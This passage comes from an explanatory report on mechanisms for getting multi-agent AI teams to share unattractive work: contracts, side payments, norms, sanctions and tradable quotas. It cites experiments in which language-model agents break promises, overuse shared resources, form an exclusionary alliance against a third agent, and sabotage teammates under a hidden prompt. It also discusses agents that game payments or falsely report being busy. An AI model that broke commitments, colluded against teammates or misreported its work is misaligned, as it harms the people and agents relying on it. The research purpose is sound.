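Contracts can affect how quickly agents learn as well as their incentives. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), a contract specifies how many cleaners to recruit and how heavily to tax the harvest. Higher taxes slowed training because the harvesters received less feedback from the apples they collected, and adding agents also made good responses harder to learn. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found that contracts were among the most effective ways to get language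 models to cooperate.

### The smallest transfer that works

A contract can also share agents' earnings regardless of who did which job. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate what share of future rewards agents must promise each other before cooperation becomes each agent's best choice, whatever the others do.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating. If both agents keep a share s of their rewards and give away the rest, cooperating costs an agent s and brings it 3(1 − s) from its partner. It is worthwhile if

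3(1 − s) ≥ s, or s ≤ 3/4.

Each agent therefore has to give away at least a quarter of what it earns.

The same calculation works for the earlier example of six agents in Cleanup, where an agent that cleans loses 0.5 apples overall and each of the others gains 0.5. If every agent keeps a share s of its apples and divides the rest equally among its teammates, the cleaner loses 0.5s and receives 0.5(1 − s) from its teammates. To keep the cleaner from losing overall, each agent can therefore keep at most half of its apples and has to give at least 10% to each teammate.

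Agents can sometimes keep more if they share only with the teammates they depend on. Willis and colleagues extend their prisoner's dilemma to three players in two ways.

| Game | Each agent keeps, with equal sharing | Each agent keeps, with the best sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Two players | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Three players, cooperating helps both others | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Three players, cooperating helps only one neighbour | 3/5 | 3/4 |

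When cooperation helps only one neighbour, each agent has to reward only the agent that can help it.

These games assume that the team always does better when another agent cooperates, but in Cleanup a team can have too many cleaners. Willis and colleagues examine a similar case with three players in which the best result requires exactly two to cooperate. If each agent keeps 3/5 of its reward, every assignment with two cooperating agents is an equilibrium, but the agents still have to agree on which two cooperate. Naming the two in advance and adjusting the shares makes each agent's role its best choice whatever the others do, but each agent can then keep only 3/11. With a shared signal for whose turn it is, each agent can still keep 3/5. A rota could provide that signal, so combining it with shared rewards may require smaller transfers than shared rewards alone.

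The calculation takes much more computation as the team grows. For n agents, it has to check n × 2^(n−1) conditions on their choices, which is 5,120 for ten agents and about 10 million for twenty. It also needs the reward for every combination of choices. In a game like Cleanup, a developer would first have to estimate these rewards by simulation.

### Who pays, and for what

In the two-agent Cleanup experiment, the only harvester received the whole benefit of the work it paid for. When there are several harvesters, each would rather let another pay. In the six-agent example, a cleaner needs slightly more than 0.5 apples to make its work worthwhile. A harvester that paid this alone would spend its entire gain, but if five harvesters each paid just over 0.1, each would keep almost 0.4.

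Yang and colleagues also report success in an Escape Room with five agents, three of which must pull the lever. This still does not test the problem properly, because either of the two agents that leave earns 10 and could easily cover the combined cost of 3 alone. The contract in the Cleanup experiment addresses the problem more directly. It splits the payment equally and lapses if any agent vetoes it, so a harvester cannot refuse to pay and still benefit from the others' payments.

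A payer also needs to know whether the work was done. In the experiment with learned payments, each agent could see the entire map, and the payment network received a signal showing who had fired the cleaning beam. Yang and colleagues periodically tested the harvester with scripted partners to find out what it was paying for. In several tests up to episode 35,000, it paid much more for removing waste than for firing the beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes it also paid for misses, probably because its training partner rarely missed by then. A learning agent could exploit this by firing without aiming, so payments, like quotas, should not be based on uses of the beam.

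Sharing earnings avoids the need to observe the work, but the software has to record everything the agents earn. All these arrangements also depend on the transfer taking place. A simulation or a platform that controls the agents' accounts can easily guarantee this, but an independent agent could promise a payment and then refuse to make it.

How quickly payments change also matters. Recipients need a payment to stay fairly steady while they learn to respond, but a payment that never changes may become too small if the work becomes more costly. The payers that Yang and colleagues trained considered only the recipient's next update, so they could undervalue a payment that takes many updates to have an effect. MOCA avoids this by finishing the agents' training in the game before training their proposals, but the agents then can't adapt their play if conditions change. A developer who wants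 both the payments and the agents' play to keep adapting could revise the payments at intervals long enough for recipients to learn from each new amount.

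## Social norms and sanctions

A side payment keeps an agent at an unattractive task only while someone pays it. A norm can keep it there without payment, because the agent expects to lose something by shirking or prefers not to shirk. A developer can introduce a norm by stating it in the agents' instructions, building it into their preferences, letting them see what their teammates do, or letting them penalise each other.

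### When agents comply

Suppose a task costs an agent c. If the agent shirks, someone notices with probability q and imposes a sanction s. Shirking saves c and costs qs on average, so the sanction deters it if

qs ≥ c.

If doing a task lowers an agent's reward by c = 2 and teammates notice shirking with probability q = 0.5, the sanction s must be at least 4 to deter shirking. Punishing the wrong agents weakens the deterrent, because an agent that does the task may still be punished. If teammates punish a working agent with probability f, deterrence requires (q − f)s ≥ c. With f = 0.25, the minimum sanction doubles to 8.

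Teammates that keep working together can also respond by withdrawing their cooperation. An agent that loses v in every later round, and values each round at d times the one before, loses dv + d²v + d³v + … in total. It therefore does the task if

c ≤ dv/(1 − d).

With d = 0.8 and v = 1.5, the limit is 6. It drops to 3 if teammates notice only half the shirking, and to about 2.9 if they always notice but forgive the agent after three rounds. Permanent exclusion is the stronger deterrent, but the team loses a worker, so the agent may doubt that its teammates would carry it out.

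Sanctions work less well if the norm is only that someone should do the job. In the volunteer's dilemma with five agents, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.25, nobody acts 18% of the time. Fining every agent 1 whenever the job stays undone doubles what each stands to lose and reduces how often nobody acts to 7%. If the norm assigns the job to one agent, a fine of just over 0.25 on that agent is enough, because it can no longer rely on someone else to act.

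The four ways of introducing a norm affect different parts of these conditions. Instructions specify an agent's duty. A built-in preference works like a sanction that follows every act of shirking, even if nobody sees it. Making conduct visible raises q, and letting agents penalise each other supplies s.

### Stating the norm

Instructions are the easiest of these to try with language models. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, five agents that produced images, text, video, code and speech shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests totaled more than 20, the software multiplied each one by (20/total)². If all five agents requested 8 units, each received 2, half of what each would have received by requesting 4.

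An agent that asks for 8 units of computing power while the others ask for 4 gets about 5.6, and the others drop to 2.8. An agent gets the most by asking for 8, whatever the others request. Restraint is the unattractive task here, and each agent benefits when the others do it.

Every prompt gave the agents the goals of doing their own work well and not overloading the server. The agents overused the server most when the prompt put their own work first. They overused it less when the prompt put avoiding overload first or didn't rank the goals, but the overuse never stopped. After each round, Huang and colleagues told the agents how much everyone had received and how far the software had cut the requests. Some agents still refused to ask for less and counted on others to do so. The experiment had only three repetitions of five rounds for each prompt, too few to estimate the size of the differences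 precisely.

The prompts set a goal for the group but did not specify how much each agent should request. Likewise, the warning in the three-step project did not specify who should take the bad step. "Request no more than 4" would be a clearer norm and easy to check, though the researchers did not test it. A selfish agent would still gain about 1.6 units if it alone broke this rule, so it would need some other reason to obey.

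Agents may not keep their own promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine language models what they and the other players had publicly announced, then asked each model for its private choice. Across six games with three to five players, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

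The average overstates how selfish the models were, because the researchers tested every possible combination of announcements, including some where breaking one's word helps everyone, such as when nobody has promised to volunteer. Models broke their word 38.4% of the time when they could gain at the group's expense, and 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group.

But some of the apparently harmless cases would be dangerous in a team with a job to do. In the study's volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0, an agent that leaves the job to a volunteer gets 1, and everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. If two agents have promised to volunteer, each gains 1 by backing out, as long as the other does not. Shi and colleagues classify this as harmless because they assume the other agents keep their promises. If both back out, everyone gets −5. An agent that is the only one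 to promise loses 5 by backing out, so it has good reason to keep its promise. Software that collects promises for a job that needs one agent should therefore accept only one.

The researchers assigned the promises, told the models to maximise their payoff and had them play only one round. Models might keep more promises if they made the promises themselves or if teammates would remember a broken one. When most models broke a promise, their reasoning usually showed little or no sign that they were aware of doing so. Asking an agent to restate its commitment before it acts might help, but this needs testing.

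### Building the norm into preferences

A developer who trains agents can make shirking unpleasant in itself. An early method was inequity aversion, which the 2018 paper that introduced Cleanup used to make agents dislike unequal rewards. As Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fairness over Equality*, the training algorithm subtracts the following amount from agent i's reward in a team of N:

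α/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) + β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0).

Here e is an agent's running total of rewards, in which older rewards fade, and the sums run over all the other agents. The weight α represents envy of agents doing better, and β represents guilt towards those doing worse. If four harvesters each have e = 10 and a cleaner has e = 0, each harvester loses 2.5β and the cleaner loses 10α. Guilt therefore discourages agents from eating while others clean, but envy lowers the cleaner's reward further. Guilt was one of the first mechanisms that led trained agents to cooperate in Cleanup.

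This method can backfire when agents differ in what they can earn. Demir and colleagues give the example of two prisoners who each serve 1 year if both cooperate and 2 years if both defect. If only one defects, that prisoner goes free and the other serves 3 years. Defecting alone saves a prisoner 1 year but puts them 3 years ahead of the other, so a guilt weight of at least 1/3 cancels the gain.

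Now suppose the second prisoner has a previous conviction that adds 5 years to every outcome.

| | First prisoner serves | Second prisoner serves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the second defects | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the first defects | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both defect | 2 | 7 | 5 |

The second prisoner is worse off than its partner in every outcome, so guilt never affects its choice. Defecting against a cooperative partner narrows the gap from 5 years to 2, so envy gives it another reason to defect. Aversion to inequality therefore discourages this prisoner from cooperating, although it supports cooperation between equals.

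The paper solves this by measuring each result on a scale from the agent's own worst outcome to its best. Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both prisoners, so there is no gap to resent. A lone defector scores 1 and its partner 0, and a guilt weight of 1/3 is again enough to deter defection. Demir and colleagues also hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard, and let agents judge fairness from what they can observe locally. In versions of the standard games with unequal agents, agents learned to cooperate sooner with these changes than with existing methods. But someone has to estimate each agent's range. If owners supplied the estimates, they could reduce their agents' duties by exaggerating what those agents could earn.

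Another approach is to train agents towards a fair result for the whole team. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise the sum of the logarithms of their expected rewards, so that doubling a poor agent's reward from 1 to 2 counts as much as doubling a rich agent's from 10 to 20. By the end of training, this team ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for a team trained to maximise total reward. In the second team, only two agents learned to harvest, while the others cleaned or did nothing.

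Optimising perfectly for fairness cannot produce a higher total than optimising perfectly for the total. The second team could have eaten three times as many apples by copying the first, so its problem was in learning. Xu and colleagues suggest that each agent had trouble connecting its reward to its own actions, as lazy agents do. The fair objective reduces this problem by giving less weight to reward signals from agents that already expect to earn a lot. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, so the second team might have caught up with more time.

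The agents ate the most apples when they gave each teammate's result 70% of the weight of their own. Equal weights led to the fewest apples eaten and the least equal division among the settings tested, and a weight of 20% also lowered the total.

Using logarithms can also reduce how much agents must care about each other before they cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, let T be the reward for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and S for cooperating alone. If agents give their partner's logarithm a weight a, mutual cooperation is stable when

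a ≥ (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

With T = 4, R = 3 and S = 1, the weight must be at least 0.26. If agents add up ordinary rewards instead, the threshold is (4 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 0.5.

### Making conduct visible

Agents may also do their share because others can see whether they do. Hughes and colleagues tested this with groups of five people playing Cleanup. In one condition, each player had a distinct colour and everyone could see how much each had recently cleaned. In the other, a player's teammates all looked alike and players saw only their own contribution. Groups cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable.

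The researchers reproduced this difference with trained agents whose rewards depended partly on their reputation. An agent lost between 2.4 and 3.0 points for each unit its cleaning fell below the group average, and between 0.16 and 0.20 for each unit above it. If one agent cleans 10 units and the other four clean nothing, the average is 2. With penalties of 2.7 and 0.18 points per unit, each idle agent loses 5.4 points and the cleaner loses 1.44. When nobody cleans, nobody loses anything, so the reputation penalty has no effect until some agent starts cleaning, perhaps by chance early in training.

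Visibility therefore worked in combination with a preference. An agent that cares only about apples has no reason to respond to a record of who cleaned, unless its teammates reward or punish it for what they see. In the three-step project, agents could see each other's claims, but this did not prevent avoidance. The trained agents also knew from the start that cleaning was the contribution that counted. In a less familiar job, a team might first need to work out which contributions to display.

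Both people and trained agents took turns cleaning the river, more so when they were identifiable, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that taking turns is easier to learn than dividing the river into territories, because a cleaner's return to the orchard is a reliable sign that waste will soon build up. Agents can therefore learn to take turns without a set schedule if they can see each other's work.

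Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, found related evidence among physicians in a hospital emergency department. When a nurse assigned patients, physicians kept their current patients longer if more work was on the way, which made them look too busy to take someone new. This delay shrank when physicians working in the same area divided the patients among themselves. Chan attributes the improvement to physicians knowing more about each other's real workload and using that knowledge to assign patients. They also gained control over who took each patient, so the improvement may not be due to that knowledge alone.

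A software agent that avoids new work by reporting that it is busy poses the same problem. Its teammates would learn more from a record of its recent progress than from the status it reports.

### Who will do the punishing

If agents do not care what others think of them, visible shirking has to lead to a sanction. But punishing takes time or reward from the punisher, while the whole team benefits if the punishment works. Agents may therefore leave punishing to others, which economists call second-order free-riding.

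In the public goods game described earlier, four players have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed returns 0.4 to each player. A player earns 12 more by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. If a punisher can pay 1 token to take away 3, it has to spend 4 to cancel that gain. If this persuades the free-rider to contribute everything in the next round, each of the other three players receives 8, so the punisher gains 4 after its costs and the two that did not punish gain 8. This is a volunteer's dilemma with three players and a cost of half the benefit. Diekmann's formula gives a 35% chance that nobody punishes.

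If players never meet again, the punisher pays 4 and gets nothing back, so a selfish player would never punish. Fehr and Gächter (2002), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, tested this with 240 students, using the same returns and the same price of 1 to take away 3. The groups changed every round, so no one met the same person twice. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once. Contributions rose over the rounds when punishment was possible and fell when it was not. In an earlier experiment by Fehr and Gächter (2000), groups that stayed together and could punish contributed almost everything by the end.

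These results come from studies of people, many of whom seem willing to pay to punish unfairness. A trained agent won't have this tendency unless the developer provides it, though language models may have learned it from human writing.

One solution is a metanorm, which also punishes agents that fail to punish. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, tried this with eight agents running Llama 3 70B. The agents ate out in groups of four and split the bill equally, so ordering an expensive meal shifted part of its cost to the others. Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four strategies:

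- Reluctant cooperators ordered expensive meals until someone punished them.
- Easy-going cooperators ordered cheap meals and never punished.
- Cooperator-punishers ordered cheap meals and punished anyone who ordered an expensive one.
- Moralists also punished agents that had failed to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its earnings with those of another agent chosen at random. It copied that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is how much more the other agent had earned. The probability is 50% if the two agents earned the same and 88% if the other agent earned 2 more.

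In two simulations, the researchers left the size of the payoff losses from punishment to the model, and reluctant cooperators became dominant. In the other four, punishing reduced an agent's payoff by 1 and being punished reduced it by 3 or 6, and reluctant cooperators disappeared. An agent does better by punishing than by doing nothing if its chance of being punished for inaction is above one third when the loss is 3, or above one sixth when the loss is 6.

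The prompts told the agents when to punish, and the agents reliably did so. The experiment is therefore not evidence that language models would choose to punish when doing so leaves them worse off. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues also ran each of the six simulations only once.

Once no defectors were left, moralists and cooperator-punishers earned the same, and agents switched between the two strategies at random. An easy-going agent would also have earned the same, since there was nobody to punish. A team could therefore lose its punishers without anyone noticing until an agent started to shirk.

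### Learning whom to punish

A developer can avoid second-order free-riding by rewarding agents for punishing others. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to collect berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 types was poisonous and, after a delay of 100 steps, cut the value of every later berry to 1. Without any rule, the agents never learned to avoid it, because the harm came too long after the mistake.

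The researchers then added a rule against eating the poisonous berry. Other agents saw a rule-breaker change colour and could hit it with a beam. The target then lost 35 points and the punisher gained a net 15. If an agent hit an innocent target, the target lost 35 points and the punisher lost 20. A 35-point fine outweighs a berry worth 4 points if an agent expects to be caught at least 11% of the time. The agents first learned not to hit innocent targets, then became better at hitting guilty ones, and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berry.

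An agent can therefore learn a useful duty from punishment even if it cannot discover the benefit itself. This is relevant to cleaning, whose benefits also come late. But the software marked the agents that broke the rule and rewarded those that punished them, so the experiment did not test whether a team could develop a norm on its own.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) included a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, in which apples grew only if the agents concentrated on removing one kind. The team had to agree on which waste to remove and also get agents to do the work. Agents could zap each other, and two hits in quick succession cost the target 10 points and removed it from the game for 25 steps. Each agent's colour showed which waste it had last cleaned or whether it had been eating instead.

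Each agent learned to predict what the group would punish, using a public record of who had zapped whom and in what situation. It received a small reward for zapping agents whose behaviour the group would probably disapprove of, and a larger penalty for zapping others. These agents agreed on one kind of waste more often than ordinary learners and earned more in total. They did not zap less, so the improvement must have come from better-aimed punishment.

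Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents that had the full public record. A similar team of language models could keep a shared log of complaints and their resolutions.

The agents also had to stop updating their idea of the norm after an early phase of training. When Vinitsky and colleagues let them continue, earnings rose sharply and then fell. The researchers are not sure why. One possibility is that once punishment had suppressed a behaviour, the agents no longer saw examples of it and forgot that it was wrong. Another is that cooperative agents received stray hits early in training, which taught the others to punish cooperation. Freezing the norm prevents both problems but also keeps the agents from adopting a better one later.

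### Correction among language models

Language models can criticise a teammate instead of fining it. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026), teams of four GPT-5.4-mini agents cooked soups against the clock and talked as they worked. In most conditions, a hidden prompt made one agent misbehave about 30% of the time by promising one thing and doing another, taking over its teammates' jobs, or leaving ingredients in inconvenient places.

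In 88% to 97% of episodes, a teammate told the faulty agent to change something. A teammate also described what had gone wrong in 61% of episodes when the agent broke its word, 54% when it took over others' jobs and 31% when it misplaced ingredients. Teams recovered most clearly from broken promises and hardly at all from misplaced ingredients, so Heo and colleagues argue that a correction must both name the faulty agent and describe the fault. However, teams may have recovered less from misplaced ingredients because that fault does more damage. Within each type of fault, teams that described the fault served only 0.2 to 0.5 more soups than the average for all teams that named the agent.

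The researchers also compared a mild prompt, which asked agents to point out bottlenecks, with a stronger one that also asked them to name who was responsible.

| Fault | Soups with the mild prompt | Soups with the stronger prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Breaks its promises | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| Takes over others' jobs | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Misplaces ingredients | 2.7 | 4.8 |

The stronger prompt helped with two of the faults but reduced a healthy team's output by 37.5%. Agents treated ordinary delays as someone's failure, and each accusation interrupted both the speaker and the target. If misplaced ingredients were the only possible fault, the stronger prompt would increase a faulty team's output by 2.1 soups and reduce a healthy team's by 3, so it would be worthwhile only if more than 59% of teams had the fault. A developer could instead use it only after output has dropped.

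These corrections could not deter the faulty agent, because the hidden prompt fixed its behavior, so its teammates could only work around it. When an agent broke its promises, 48% of its teammates' corrective messages said that the senders would change their own plans, often to do the missed job themselves. This is sensible when the agent cannot change, but it would teach a learning agent that others will do its work.

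### Norms that maintain pointless or harmful duties

The condition qs ≥ c does not depend on whether a task is useful. Suppose each of five agents must write a report that nobody reads. Writing it takes 1 unit of effort, and an agent that skips it faces a 50% chance of losing 3 units. Each agent is better off writing the report, so the team wastes 5 units of effort per round. Boyd and Richerson, whose model Warnakulasuriya and colleagues adapted, made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

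The agents that learned from public sanctions sometimes ended up with a norm of this kind. In a second game, they planted red, green or blue berries, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. Half the agents got twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half got twice as much from green. If a group happened to plant blue early and punished agents that didn't help, it could settle on blue. Planting all red or all green would have left half the agents better off and none worse off, but an agent that switched alone risked punishment for planting a colour that grew slowly.

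A rule that serves no purpose of its own can still help agents learn during training. Köster and colleagues also tested a second taboo, against a harmless berry. Groups with both taboos became better at avoiding the poisonous berry, earned more in the middle of training, and were less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents. The researchers think the extra rule gave agents more practice in punishing and complying. The advantage in earnings later disappeared, perhaps because enforcing the extra rule lost points, since even a correctly aimed punishment reduced the group's total by 20. A developer could use such a rule for practice and remove it once the agents have learned to enforce the important one.

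A norm can also benefit some members of a team at the expense of another. Huang and colleagues had agents A, B and C share a processor with 20 hours of cheap time, but their jobs needed 30 in total. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move another to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A promoted C after finishing its first stage, since B was next in line anyway. C promoted A in four of the six trials, explaining in one message, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When these favours were free, A and C tended to finish their jobs while B could not afford to. A fee of $80 per favour made this less common.

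Agents in such an arrangement are unlikely to end it, because the first to stop loses out. Someone outside the team can test the arrangement by suspending a duty and its sanctions for all agents at once in a random half of projects, then comparing the results with the other half. The trial should last long enough for delayed harm to appear. In Cleanup, for example, a team that stops cleaning a clean river will gather more apples at first, before pollution builds up and slows apple growth.

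## Choosing among the mechanisms and combining them

A rota, a side payment and a norm can all get the same neglected job done, but they fail in different ways. A developer can often rule one out early by checking what the team's software can observe and enforce.

### What each mechanism requires

| | Rota or other quota | Side payment | Norm with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of costs | Unnecessary for coverage, but necessary for a cheap assignment | Necessary for setting the price, unless agents bid | A rough upper limit, so that shirking costs more than working |
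| Observation of work | Whether the agent on duty did the job | Which agent did the job, and how well | Who shirked and who did not |
| Enforcement | Someone has to respond to missed turns | Someone has to collect and pay out the transfers | Agents have to be willing to punish, or dislike shirking |
| Transferable reward | No | Yes | No |
| Lasting team | Yes, for at least one full cycle | No | Only if the sanction is a loss of future cooperation |

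Quotas are easiest to check when the only question is whether an agent reached the required level. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby water. An inspector can hardly measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but can easily see whether a mine has adopted a cleaner technology. Similarly, software can more easily confirm that an agent ran a set of tests than measure how much the tests were worth.

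Weitzman also rejects the common argument that setting prices takes less information than setting quantities. To set the right price for a job, a developer has to know how much work agents would do at that price, which takes the same knowledge of costs and benefits as setting the right quantity. Companies rarely use prices to allocate work internally, and Ford and General Motors both abandoned the practice after limited trials.

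A rota and balanced payments give agents with the same costs the same average return, as in the three-step project, so the choice between them depends on the other requirements. A team that may soon break up needs the payments, and a team whose software cannot transfer reward needs the rota.

### Trading turns

When a task takes some agents more effort than others, a fixed rota wastes effort. Suppose one task comes up per round, and it takes 2, 5 or 8 units of effort depending on which of three agents does it. Over three rounds, a rota uses 15 units. Giving every turn to the agent that needs the least effort would use only 6, but that agent would do all the work.

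The agents can share this saving of 9 by trading turns. At a price of 4 per turn, the agent with the lowest cost takes over the other two agents' turns.

| | Cost-2 agent | Cost-5 agent | Cost-8 agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost under the rota | 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Cost of work after trading | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Payment | Receives 8 | Pays 4 | Pays 4 | 0 |
| Gain from trading | 4 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

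Any price between 2 and 5 leads to the same assignment and changes only how the agents share the gain. The lowest-cost agent could hold out for almost 5, about what it would receive in the second-price auction described earlier. It could not get more, because the cost-5 agent would then do its own turn and offer to take the cost-8 agent's as well.

Unlike the auction, trading needs no outside money and has a fallback, because the rota still applies if a trade fails. Some worthwhile trades will fail, since agents may exaggerate or understate their costs when they bargain, but the team will still complete the task at a cost of at most 15.

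Economists call this arrangement a tradable quota, and its best-known use is in pollution control. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, credits the idea to Dales, who proposed in 1968 that polluters trade a fixed number of permits. Montgomery proved in 1972 that a tax on pollution can achieve the same result if the regulator knows the costs.

The agents need enough points to make the trades. Weitzman, in *Is the price system or rationing more effective*, concludes that when needs vary widely or incomes are fairly equal, prices are better than rationing at directing a scarce good to those who need it. Here the scarce good is relief from work. If the cost-8 agent has only 3 points left, it cannot pay 4, so it does its own turn and the total cost rises from 6 to 12. A developer can prevent this by giving every agent the same trading allowance at the start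 of each cycle.

Trading also concentrates the work, so if the cheapest agent holds all three turns and breaks down, the team misses three tasks instead of one. The software should therefore hold back each payment until the job is done and limit how many turns one agent can take. With a limit of two turns per cycle, the cheapest agent would ideally take over the cost-8 agent's turn, for a total cost of 9.

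### Fixing the amount of work or its price

Tradable turns fix how much work the team does and let a price determine who does it. A developer could instead pay a fixed price for each unit of work and let the agents decide how much to do. Weitzman's 1974 paper compares fixing a price with fixing a quantity when costs are uncertain.

Suppose a team checks documents, and the developer expects 10 hours to be the best amount. At 10 hours, one more hour would cost 10 points and bring 10 points of benefit. This marginal cost rises by 2 points with each hour worked. Once the plan is in place, every hour turns out to cost 2 points more or 2 points less than expected, with equal probability. If the developer has ordered 10 hours, the team does 10 either way. If the developer pays 10 points per hour, the team does 9 hours when costs are high and 11 when they are low.

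The advantage of the price over the quantity is

Δ = σ²(c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the marginal cost, c is how much the marginal cost rises with each unit of work, and b is how much the marginal benefit falls. A positive Δ favours the price and a negative one favours the quantity. In this example, σ² = 4 and c = 2.

If the benefit of each additional hour falls slowly (b = 0.5), Δ is 0.75. When costs are high, dropping the last hour saves 11 points and loses 10.25 points of benefit. When costs are low, an extra hour costs 9 points and brings 9.75. The team gains 0.75 points from its flexibility in both cases.

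If the benefit falls steeply, with b = 6, Δ is −2. Dropping the last hour still saves 11 points but now loses 13 points of benefit, and an extra hour costs 9 points but adds only 7 points of benefit, so the team should do 10 hours whatever the cost turns out to be.

A price also works badly if jobs become costly when they become valuable. In the case with b = 0.5, if the benefit of an hour rises or falls by 2 points along with its cost, the price goes from 0.75 better than the quantity to 1.25 worse. A busy week could have this effect on a team, because agents have more rewarding work to do when there are more mistakes to catch.

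Weitzman warns that prices are especially hard to use when marginal costs are nearly flat, since a small error in the price leads to far too much work or far too little. This could easily happen in a team of identical agents. If each agent gives up 5 points to do a job, none will do it for a payment of 4.9 points, but all will for 5.1.

A mandatory step is an extreme case of a steeply falling benefit, because the first agent to do it saves the project and a second adds nothing. Weitzman's comparable examples are an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights and a factory where a shortage of a specialised ball bearing leaves workers and materials idle at every later stage. In such cases the developer should fix the quantity.

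A price can still determine who does the work. When many producers supply the same good, Weitzman suggests fixing the total by command and using a price to divide it among them. Suppose four agents share the 10 hours of checking, and each one's marginal cost rises by 8 points per hour, so that the team's total cost rises as before. The table gives the gain from using a price to divide the hours instead of assigning each agent a fixed 2.5.

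| Fall in benefit per hour | Agents' costs | Fixed price per hour | Tradable quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Vary independently | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | Rise and fall together | 0.75 | 0 |
| 6 | Vary independently | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | Rise and fall together | −2 | 0 |

When the benefit falls steeply, tradable quotas work better than the price whether or not the agents' costs move together. If the costs move together, as they may for copies of one language model, the agents have no reason to trade, so tradable quotas work no better than fixed ones.

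The formula assumes that agents can vary the amount of work smoothly and that costs are only moderately uncertain, so it is more reliable for choosing a method than for estimating the size of the gain. It also assumes that the developer can't change a decision for some time. The choice matters less if the developer can revise the price after every round.

A developer can also combine prices and quotas. Weitzman's 2018 paper points out that a fixed price with a minimum and maximum quantity can do at least as well as a price or a quota alone, because each is a special case of the combination. In Cleanup, the developer could reward agents for each piece of waste they remove and require at least one agent to be on cleaning duty at all times.

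### When willing agents may be the wrong ones

A payment attracts the agents that lose the least by doing a job, but these may not be the ones that do it best. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, studies a regulator that knows how willing people are to act and the average benefit to others, but not whose actions bring the most benefit. The regulator can use any schedule of prices, but for an activity that benefits others, the policy with the best worst-case result is a minimum quantity for everyone.

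Suppose reviewing a document costs one agent 1 point and another agent 7. One of the two reviews is worth 10 to the team and the other nothing, but the developer doesn't know which. A payment of 5 points, the average value, attracts only the first agent. The team gains 9 if that agent's review is the useful one and loses 1 otherwise. If the developer requires both agents to review, the team gains 10 − 8 = 2 either way.

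If the developer knows that willing agents tend to bring more benefit, Kang finds that the best policy is instead a uniform subsidy equal to the average benefit. In the example, the willing agent's review would be worth at least 5, so paying for that review alone would gain at least 4, compared with 2 from requiring both. Before setting a payment, a developer can test whether willing agents bring more benefit by having every agent review a sample of documents and comparing the results.

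### A comparison with language models

The closest thing to a direct comparison of mechanisms is *CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues call the first comparative study of its kind. They put six language models, all since overtaken by newer ones, through four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off:

- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a public goods game with three players, where contributions grow by 50%;
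- a trust game, where one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, where two sellers gain by undercutting each other.

The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, and ran nearly every possible match-up three times. They compared the plain games with four mechanisms. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners each round but could see their new partners' recent behaviour. A fuller version also showed what had happened in those partners' earlier matches.

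With mediation, players could let a mediator decide for them according to a public plan, such as cooperating only if everyone used the mediator. With contracts, players proposed payments that depended on their actions, voted on the proposals, then accepted or rejected the winning one.

The table gives average payoffs over the four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

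| Model | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation | Fuller reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
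| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| All models | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

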